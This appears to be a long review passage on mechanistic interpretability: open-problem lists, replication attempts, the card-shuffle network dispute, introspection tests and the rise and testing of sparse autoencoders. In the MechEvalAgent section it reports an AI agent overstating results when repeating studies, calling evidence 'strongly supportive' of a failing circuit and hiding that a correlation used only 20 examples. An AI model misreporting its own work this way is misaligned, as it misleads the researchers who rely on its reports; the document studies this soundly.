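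Easy problems were much more likely than harder ones to have attracted some work. Twelve of those 94 entries are rated a plain A for difficulty, and six or seven of the twelve list some work, compared with only nine or ten of the other 82. The 23 entries on toy language models list none, although Nanda had devoted a post to arguing for studying such models. Algorithmic tasks account for nine to eleven of the entries with work, although he had said they excited him less than some other areas.

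These figures understate how much research people did on the problems. A finished study gets into the table only if someone leaves a comment about it and Bailey approves the comment. The row for entry 2.4, on three-letter acronyms, shows only that somebody claimed the problem in July 2023. But García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) published a solution, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, at AISTATS, a refereed conference. They found a circuit of eight attention heads in GPT-2 Small, four of which contribute most of its effect by copying the right capital letter. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average output, the model predicted acronyms slightly better than before.

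The row for problem 2.23 is still empty, even though Nanda himself co-wrote a paper on it. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit in which some heads, puzzlingly, make the correct name less likely, and the problem was to find out what these heads do in other texts. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave an answer for one of them. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model may predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head lowers the probability of "love", which makes "war" more likely. The researchers attributed 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text to this mechanism.

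Having two tables also made it harder to avoid duplicated work. In November 2023 someone claimed problem 3.11 in the original table, on whether a model trained on several kinds of arithmetic learns the same circuits as models trained on one. In January 2024 someone else claimed the same problem in the Coda version. Neither table shows the claim made in the other.

Even a complete table wouldn't show how much Nanda's list influenced anyone. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that they chose acronyms because a model has to predict three tokens in a row, while earlier circuit studies had looked at one. They might have picked the task without the list. They also used TransformerLens, which Nanda created, so he affected the field in another way, by making some models much easier to study, and some experiments much easier to run, than others.

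Nanda stopped recommending the list in July 2024, when he wrote in a note added to the introduction that it was fairly out of date and didn't cover SAEs at all. The instructions at the top of Bailey's table don't include this warning, and three people claimed problems from the first three areas between January and May 2025. One of them chose five-digit addition and subtraction, for which the table already linked to a 2023 explanation of addition.

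### From small tasks to doubts about methods

In mid-2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published project ideas that its interpretability team had collected while deciding what to do next. The team wrote that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field but no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. Much of the new list was about SAEs and similar methods, including a public benchmark for comparing SAEs and a study of whether SAE features still work on other kinds of text.

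Apollo also organized the much broader review by Sharkey and colleagues, on behalf of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. Its 29 authors, who included Nanda and his critic Stephen Casper, came from 18 organizations, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and several universities. The review came out as a preprint in January 2025 and appeared that September in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a refereed journal.

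In most of his problems, Nanda had assumed that the available tools worked well enough to find something interesting. A beginner might look for a neuron that responds to a certain kind of computer code, or for the circuit that closes a bracket. Sharkey and colleagues were much more concerned with whether such searches find the right things. They argued that researchers lacked a sound theory of how to divide a network into meaningful parts and needed better ways to validate explanations. On this view, someone who finds a "code neuron" has to ask whether a single neuron is a sensible unit to study. The review also covers the practical uses of interpretability and the social questions it raises. Nanda's own team turned further towards practical goals later in 2025.

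Nanda had partly anticipated these doubts. His list included 11 problems on finding cases where current techniques break, and four on building small networks that violate the field's assumptions. For example, he suggested looking for a task that makes a network represent a feature nonlinearly. But these were 15 of 339 entries, and a newcomer could easily choose a project without facing such doubts.

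The review is also much less useful to a person with two free weeks. It doesn't grade its problems by difficulty or provide a table for claiming them, and some of its questions could occupy a research group for years.

### Whether lists help or narrow the field

Supporters of lists can point to the people who used Bailey's table. One wanted a topic for a bachelor's thesis, another was doing a project for an introductory AI safety course, and a third linked to what appears to be the final project for a university class. People like these may have no supervisor who works on interpretability. A list saves them from searching for an open question in research scattered across forums, laboratory websites and preprints.

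Nanda also directed people towards work that the field tends to neglect. At least ten of his entries involve replicating earlier results. In one, he suggests choosing a paper from the older research on BERT and repeating its work on GPT-2, which would introduce a newcomer to the literature that NLP researchers accused the field of ignoring.

The table offers only limited support for the objection that a list by one prominent researcher gives him too much influence, especially when he also mentors newcomers and hires some of them. People seem to have cared more about what they could finish than about what Nanda was enthusiastic about, since otherwise they would probably have done more on toy language models and less on algorithmic tasks.

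The complaint that lists favor small problems is stronger. Nanda openly left out important questions that he couldn't make concrete, and the work listed in the table leans even further towards easy tasks than his selection did. Casper had already criticized the field for studying such simple tasks. But people also finish easy projects faster and may be keener to report them, which could explain some of the table's lean. Nobody appears to have surveyed newcomers about how they chose their problems, so it is unclear whether the list steered them away from harder questions or gave them a first project they would not otherwise have done.

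A list can also be wrong about which problems are open. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published a list of conceptual projects in 2022. A later retrospective found that one of them, a comparison of two ways of training AI agents, already had a rich academic literature when the list came out. The retrospective's writer knew of no attempt at another project, arguably the most valuable one left.

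Having many authors reduces the influence of any one person's taste but doesn't remove it. Six of the review's authors worked at Apollo, which also combined everyone's views into one text. Four of them (Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Stefan Heimersheim) had contributed ideas to Apollo's own list the year before. The review came with a notice that it did not necessarily represent the views of any individual author, so readers can't tell who disagreed with which priority. Apollo's earlier list was clearer because it gave the proposer's first name beside each idea. Journal reviewers could check whether the review described past research fairly, but they had no experiment that would show whether it had picked the right problems.

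Small tasks remain popular as exercises. In April 2026 Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) challenged the public to explain how two small transformers find the largest number in a list, a task closely related to Nanda's entry 3.5. The lab supplied the trained models and a starter notebook, and asked for a clear explanation with labeled plots. David Bau of Northeastern University, who runs the lab, co-wrote the 2025 review.

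## Whether published findings hold up when others repeat them

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, a program built on the coding agent Claude Code that reads a research project, reruns the code and fills in a checklist. They tried it on 30 projects, which included some of the small problems that attracted newcomers, such as completing acronyms and finding the largest number in a list. Human researchers had produced only ten of the projects. An AI agent had produced the other 20, of which ten tried to repeat known results and ten studied open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

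### What the automated checks found

More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, meaning roughly that the plan, results and conclusions didn't fit together.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run. One reproducibility item is whether a block of code duplicates another. Duplicated code is untidy but doesn't make a result wrong, and human checkers agreed with MechEvalAgent on this item only 30% to 40% of the time.

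The coherence figure depends heavily on a single check for whether the key results come with error bars, confidence intervals or a statistical test. All 20 agent-made projects failed it, as did four of the ten human-written ones. Those 24 projects are 80% of the total, so apparently every project with a coherence failure failed this check. If so, the other six human-written projects had no coherence failures. The gap between human-written and agent-made projects was much smaller when averaged over the whole checklist. Human-written projects passed 78.9% of the checks, compared with 75.0% for the agent's repeats of known results and 75.7% for its open-ended studies.

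In the examples that Bai and colleagues describe in detail, the human projects have problems with their code, while the agent's make false claims. One human project, on how language models keep track of characters' beliefs, included a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket. Another, on erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for its probes and simulated attacks. Nobody can check these projects' results from the published files, but the results may well be correct.

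The unsupported conclusions came from the AI agent, so they don't count against the original studies. When the agent tried to repeat the study by Wang and colleagues, it wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit scored −4.2% on a scale where the full model scores 100%. In its acronym project, it reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full set gave 0.72.

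Three of the paper's authors also went through the checklist by hand, one person per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. Some of the 51 reflect different readings of the checklist, for example on duplicated code. The people who judged the program's work had helped to create it, and they rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

The human-written sample is also narrow because David Bau, of Bau Lab, co-wrote seven of the ten projects. The results therefore reflect one network of collaborators more than the field as a whole.

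### Two explanations of one small network

Researchers can run code without errors and still explain the results incorrectly. The best-documented case concerns a small network with one hidden layer that learns to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing one after another always gives the same result as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to name that single shuffle. In the usual setup, which *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still follows, the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, and researchers test it on the remaining 8,640. It ends up getting almost all of them right.

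Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account the network turns the two shuffles, a and b, into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer c. The score for c is

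tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back where it started. With the simplest matrices, the trace counts the cards that end up in their original places, so the right answer scores five and a wrong one scores three at most. The network mainly used a more compact version of these matrices, which lowers every score by one.

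The evidence for the theory looked good. The network gives each of the 120 answers a score, and two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variation in those scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only these two patterns, the network's test loss fell by 70%. They also reported finding the matrices in its weights and activations, and removing the parts that were important according to their theory ruined its performance. The paper appeared at ICML in 2023.

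A year later the same conference published a different explanation, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The team copied the earlier setup and trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. They concluded that most neurons check a simple fact about the result, such as whether the first card ends up in fifth place, and that the networks don't multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1.

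Such a neuron can do this by adding two numbers, one for each shuffle. The first shuffle moves the first card to one of five places, and the second shuffle moves the card in one of those places to fifth. The first card ends up fifth only if these two places are the same. For the first shuffle, the neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. For the second, it uses the same values with the signs reversed. If the first card goes to second place and the second shuffle moves the card in second place to fifth, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in fourth place to fifth, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, which counts against every answer with the first card in fifth place. The neuron outputs zero for negative sums, so a partner neuron with all its signs reversed handles those. Twenty-five checks, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.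 These neurons distinguish sets of shuffles that mathematicians call cosets.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. Removing the neurons that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Reversing the signs for only one of the two shuffles cut accuracy to zero, but reversing both did not reduce it, as the account predicts. They also changed the neurons so that a negative sum produced a positive output instead of zero. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix theory does not predict.

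They also proved that a network using cosets would produce scores that correlate with the trace, so the scores fitted both theories. They discussed the work with Chughtai and thanked Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the neurons correctly. The matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space and rearrange them exactly as the shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron's response to a shuffle depends on where one of these vectors goes. One team had therefore recognized pieces of a matrix, and the other a check on a card. Neither had fully worked out how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues found neurons for all 25 pairs of vectors, and the neurons' outputs add up to give the right answer the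 highest score.

This account also explains a puzzling result in the 2023 paper, that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs at least 100.

The earlier tests couldn't settle the dispute because largely the same weights are important under both theories, so removing them hurts the network whichever theory is right. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been working as the coset theory says, and the results went in the same direction as before. An intervention can refute an explanation, but passing the test is weak evidence for the explanation if a network that works differently would pass too.

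Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, called a compact proof. A program builds an idealized network from the explanation, calculates how far the real network could depart from it, and uses that to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. On 100 newly trained networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and many of these turned out to depart from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves cautious assumptions that may be unnecessary. Overall, the first two teams' observations held up much better than the explanations. The neurons in all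 of the networks had the properties those teams reported, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

Lan and colleagues open their case for new auditing systems with this dispute, which shows that peer reviewers can approve two conflicting explanations. Their claim that the methods made the two papers impossible to compare is less convincing, because Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the earlier setup. The difficulty was that more than one theory fitted the data. Wu and colleagues did part of their work at MATS, which lists the paper under its summer 2024 cohort, so short programs can produce careful checks of earlier research.

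### Features and steering in Llama 3.1

Outsiders could train their own copies of the card network, but not of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in Anthropic's large sparse autoencoder (SAE) study of May 2024. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore tested the study's main claims on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller public model. They used SAEs that other researchers had already trained for each of its 32 layers.

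Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. They then steered the model by strengthening or weakening the feature. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it continued with coffee when they strengthened the feature. Weakening the feature removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

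Other features were less reliable. One labeled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", and when the team suppressed it, a story about a funeral mentioned a casket instead. A mild push on the only tennis feature in one layer changed the model's answer for favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger push produced tennis. A feature labeled as about climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens. The team also wrote lists of words to match the labels of five coffee-related features in a single layer, and the matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists.

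Ronge and colleagues chose these examples and say they are neither exhaustive nor representative. The examples are enough to show that a feature's label can't be trusted without a test, which matters for anyone using the feature as a safety control. They don't show how often labels fail or whether the features in Claude have the same problems.

Some of the trouble may come from the features' labels rather than the features themselves. Another AI model wrote the labels from texts that activate each feature, without seeing how the feature affects the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that a different labeling method made steering with SAE features about as effective as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, and far more effective than an earlier study had found.

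Differences between SAEs can also make steering results hard to repeat. According to *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the feature directions in a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma all have length one, while a sample from the Llama set that Ronge and colleagues used had lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. The same steering setting can therefore push each model by a different amount, and a researcher who copies the setting without accounting for length may get a different result.

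### Introspection in Claude and in open models

Other researchers have had more trouble with a claim about introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, of Anthropic, added a direction representing a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms. Lindsey suggested that the models might just be detecting unusual activity, and did not claim that they can monitor all their own thoughts.

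An independent researcher tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest public models, and got no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. With weak injections, Llama wrote normally but didn't mention the injected concept. With strong ones, it named the concept, but the rest of the text was nonsense.

This rules out the idea that every large chat model will pass the test, but not much more. The researcher tested only two concepts, ran a compressed version of Llama to save money, and had to use different injection software from Anthropic's. Each combination of concept, injection strength and prompt also had only 20 trials. Twenty failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time if the true success rate for a combination were 20%, as with Claude, but about 36% of the time if it were 5%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting how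 large an effect a negative result still allows, which would have been useful here.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) had partial success with other open models. The models could often tell that something had been injected, but were poor at identifying it and often made up an answer. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Because injection can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, Lederman and Mahowald added several controls. They still found evidence of introspection, although they had to revise their interpretation of one control after releasing an earlier version of the paper.

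A further experiment suggests that some information about the concept does survive. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into Qwen 32B, another open model, during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it. The model then had to pick the concept's number from a freshly shuffled list, so a general tendency to say "yes" or to repeat the concept's name would not have helped. Its answers still carried information about which concept was injected. Injection also shifted the answers to unrelated, confusing questions by up to 25.8 percentage points in one condition, so bias explains part of the effect.

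Several groups have found that models can detect when a concept has been injected into their activations, so that part of Lindsey's claim is fairly secure. The evidence that models can identify which concept was injected is weaker for models other than Claude. It is unclear whether Claude is different, because only Anthropic can run the experiment on Claude's activations.

### Circuit tracing in GPT-2

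Circuit tracing has held up better. Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 to produce attribution graphs of the features at work on a prompt. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a team at Goodfire wrote its own graph-building code and trained the necessary feature dictionary, with 589,824 features, on GPT-2 Small. The team then tried the method on a task that Michael Hanna and colleagues had explained in 2023. The model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, and Hanna's group had shown that certain neurons lower the probability of earlier years and raise that of later ones.

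Goodfire's features behaved much the same way, and the team found them without the earlier study's laborious experiments. One feature activated before the later years in a list of dates, even when one of them was in Roman numerals.

The details matched less well. Some of the most influential features promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so one of them could promote 62 after 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones. The team had selected features using one prompt and then picked clear or interesting examples by hand. It suggested that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The experiment is good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the graphs show how the model actually computes its answer.

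### Whether a finding should carry over to another model

In all the steering and introspection tests, researchers tested claims about Claude on other models, which makes failures hard to interpret. If a result doesn't appear in Llama, the original claim may have been wrong, or it may be true only of Claude.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that researchers first need to say what they expect to be the same across models. Two models might have parts that do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, connect to other parts in similar ways or have similar weights. He tested two of these possibilities on attention heads that attend to the previous token, like the early head in the induction circuit. He used four sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models, with nine separately trained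 copies of each.

The heads appeared at very consistent times across all 36 models, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the heads attended to the previous token. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier. The heads' positions varied much more, so a claim that such heads exist should carry over within this family, but a claim about which layer they are in may not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and all the models had trained on the same data, so the result is weak evidence about whether findings carry over from Claude to Llama.

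Chughtai and colleagues had found the same problem in their card networks. The networks all seemed to use the same general method, but which matrices they learned, and in what order, varied with the random starting values. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports a similar result in larger models. Its method for predicting the side effects of steering also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, but the results did not support a single mechanism common to all the models.

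### Whether informal work does worse

These cases don't show that informal work is less reliable than peer-reviewed work. Anthropic released its feature and circuit-tracing studies on its own website, and the basic results of both held up when others repeated them. The conflicting explanations of the card network both passed review at ICML. But researchers tend to repeat famous, surprising or affordable studies, so a few cases aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for either kind of work.

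Bai and colleagues can't compare published research with forum posts or laboratory articles either, because all ten of their human-written projects were published research. They also have no benchmark from outside interpretability. Missing files and missing error bars are common complaints throughout machine learning, so a failure rate of 90% would indicate a problem particular to interpretability only if other machine-learning projects did better on the same checklist.

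A fair comparison would need random samples of forum posts, laboratory articles, workshop papers and conference papers from the same years, plus a sample of machine-learning papers on other subjects. Checkers would write down each work's main claim in advance and, as far as possible, would not know where it had appeared. They would record separately whether the code ran, whether it gave the reported numbers, and whether the claim held up on new data and in a fair test against rival explanations. They would put tests on another model in their own category. The analysis would also have to account for model size and the authors' experience, since a beginner's forum post and an article by a large team at Anthropic are both informal publications.

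Such a study would take a lot of work. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 60% and 75%, it would need about 150 works in each group. Bai and colleagues' checkers spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written project, so comparing just two groups would take about 1,000 hours. That estimate covers only checking each work against a checklist. Stander and colleagues needed a whole research project to test one explanation of one small network. Organizations that specialize in replication, such as Second Look Research, could do some of the work, but they would have to include obscure studies as well as famous ones.

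## How shared assumptions spread, with sparse autoencoders as the example

Repeating an experiment doesn't test an assumption that everyone involved shares. The best example in mechanistic interpretability is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which became the field's most popular tool in 2024, before there was much evidence that it outperformed simpler methods at anything useful.

### What SAEs assume

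The usual case for SAEs rests on three assumptions about a model's activations. The first is that features are directions, so the activations at any moment are a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The second is superposition, meaning that the model has more features than its activations have dimensions. The third is that only a few features are present at a time, so a method that looks for descriptions with few parts should find the features the model uses.

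Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the starting point as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where x is a list of n activation values, the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and most of the a's are zero. An SAE receives only x. Its encoder turns x into m numbers, z₁ to zₘ, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

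‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes feature activity. The decoder reflects the assumption that features are directions, because it can only add directions together. The size of the dictionary reflects the assumption of superposition, since m is often 16 to 64 times n. The penalty reflects the assumption of sparsity, though several newer designs instead limit how many features can be active.

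The formula doesn't reward an SAE for finding the model's own features, and the penalty can favor the wrong ones. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length one for "red" and "square", and a text activates both at strength 1. An SAE with a separate item for each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with a single item for "red square", pointing halfway between the two, reproduces the activations at a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. If red squares are common in the training data, the SAE may learn an item that the model doesn't use.

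Christopher Potts of Stanford points out a related problem in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a song he wrote in 2026 about the field's quarrels. An SAE can store a concept in one item or split it across several, and the penalty is the same if the total activity is the same. Researchers who see only the trained SAE can't tell which version, if either, matches the model.

These ideas are much older than the field. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey traces sparse coding to neuroscience research from 1996. Potts adds that SPINE, a 2017 method that built on course notes from 2011, had already applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors.

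### How SAEs became the default

After his 2022 forum report on the method, Sharkey co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) with Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and others. Its acknowledgments list much of the network that would spread SAEs. MATS helped Cunningham, funders of AI safety work gave grants to two other authors, and the company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI computing resources for the project. Anthropic published its own study of the method the same year.

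Anthropic's large study of Claude 3 Sonnet followed in May 2024. To advertise it, the company briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which brought the bridge into every conversation. Potts calls this the moment when the field went all-in. For the next ten months, he says, people used "mech interp" to mean SAEs, and he often met junior researchers who couldn't imagine another approach. In August 2024 he wrote on Twitter that the convergence on SAEs seemed premature because they had no record of empirical successes. Potts works on rival methods, so he had his own reasons to object, but he is right that Anthropic had not compared the demonstration with simply asking a model to talk about the bridge.

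In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the number of excited young people Nanda was mentoring. Garriga-Alonso says he didn't follow the enthusiasm at its height, so this is an impression, but publication records are consistent with it. Nanda co-wrote at least nine of the works on SAEs or close relatives of them that Korznikov and colleagues cite. These include four SAE designs, the largest public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, the standard benchmark, and two papers that criticize SAEs.

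Nanda's own public explanation is mostly about why he lost confidence in SAEs. In March 2025, he and his team at Google DeepMind wrote in a forum post (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) that they and much of the community had put a lot of energy into SAEs, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". Arthur Conmy, a co-author and former fellow of Nanda's, agreed in the discussion that SAEs were underperforming relative to that investment. Nanda didn't say there how much his own enthusiasm had contributed to it.

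Free tools gave people a practical reason to work on SAEs. Producing DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection of SAEs took more than a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3. Potts estimates that repeating the training would cost $210,000 to $350,000, excluding the cost of running Gemma to collect activations. The website Neuronpedia let anyone look up the collection's features and their automatically written labels. A student could therefore study SAE features without training anything, while someone who preferred a different way of dividing up a model's activations had no comparable collection. ARENA taught newcomers to use SAEs, and Nanda praised them in his 2024 reading list.

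### The tests of early 2025

Four sets of largely negative results came out between January and March 2025.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores differ between trained models and models that have learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples also activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original.

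This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. A random network still receives real words, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained model, but not in the random copies, so the SAEs had picked up a difference that the score didn't reflect. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title attributes the problem to the metrics. Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023 on a one-layer model, where the scores did separate trained from random. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random in small models, so passing the check on a small model doesn't guarantee that a large one will pass.

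In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for a practical benefit from SAEs. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and trained probes on Gemma's activations, either directly or through SAE features. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from that set plus SAE probes. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on fresh data.

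The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, because a probe using a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn false patterns than one using thousands of raw numbers. But the SAE probes gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. Two of the co-authors, Nanda and his DeepMind colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had built SAE tools themselves.

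*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provided the comparison that Golden Gate Claude had lacked. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features and tested how well various methods could detect each concept in a text or make Gemma write about it. For steering, another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets zero.

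| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
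| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Counting words detected concepts far better than SAE features did. Bad labels explain most of that gap. A feature with the wrong label detects something other than the intended concept, while the other methods learn the concept from examples. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose an SAE feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve. SAE features still steered better than linear probes, so a method that is good at detecting a concept may be poor at producing it.

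The DeepMind team tested SAEs on the safety problem of recognizing users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. They predicted that probes using only a few SAE features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so transfer better. Instead, an ordinary linear probe transferred better, scoring above 0.999 on the new data, where 1 is perfect. SAE probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their scores fell more on unfamiliar data. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations helped but didn't close the gap.

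SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless set contained questions, and one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Removing such clues from the data also helped the linear probes, so the final comparison understates what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws with simpler tools.

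The linear probe's success is some evidence for the assumption that features are directions, since a linear probe can only detect a direction. It shows that information about harmful intent is available as a direction, but not that Gemma uses it.

Nanda said this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had failed at several practical tasks, researchers kept finding flaws in the features, and the few successes looked contrived. If SAEs were as good as people hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

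### Tests of the benchmarks in 2026

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 together for each example. The data therefore met the assumptions about directions and superposition exactly, and the team gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

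This test is the most direct evidence against the assumption that sparsity recovers the features. It also shows how much the autoencoder's design matters. When all features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none. Unlike the features in this test, real features depend on one another, so the percentages may not hold for language models.

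The team then used real activations from Gemma and Llama to compare normal SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs did almost as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

"Close" was a loose requirement, though, because each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With completely fixed random directions, one design explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored at most 0.62 for editing facts instead of about 0.73. An SAE with fixed directions matched a normal one only on probing. Probing is therefore a poor measure of what an SAE has learned, and reconstruction and editing are better ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate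 SAEs, not a judgment of the method.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) then audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, which he had helped create. Two of its metrics measure how a classifier changes when a researcher removes the SAE features most relevant to it. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With 50 removed, one metric's scores for the same SAE varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 23% of the average. Chanin advises against using either metric.

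The other metrics were more stable but often couldn't separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant came out best in each round of training. Researchers often justify a new SAE design by a small improvement on such scores, so some of the apparent progress since 2024 may be noise. Apart from reconstruction, the most reliable metric used the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled to show that SAEs were not helping.

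### The replies

Sam Marks, who had co-developed a method for tracing circuits through SAE features, told the DeepMind team that it had tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that transfer better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classifiers in general. Marks also thought that when a method that doesn't use interpretability performs best, people should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole, not only of SAEs.

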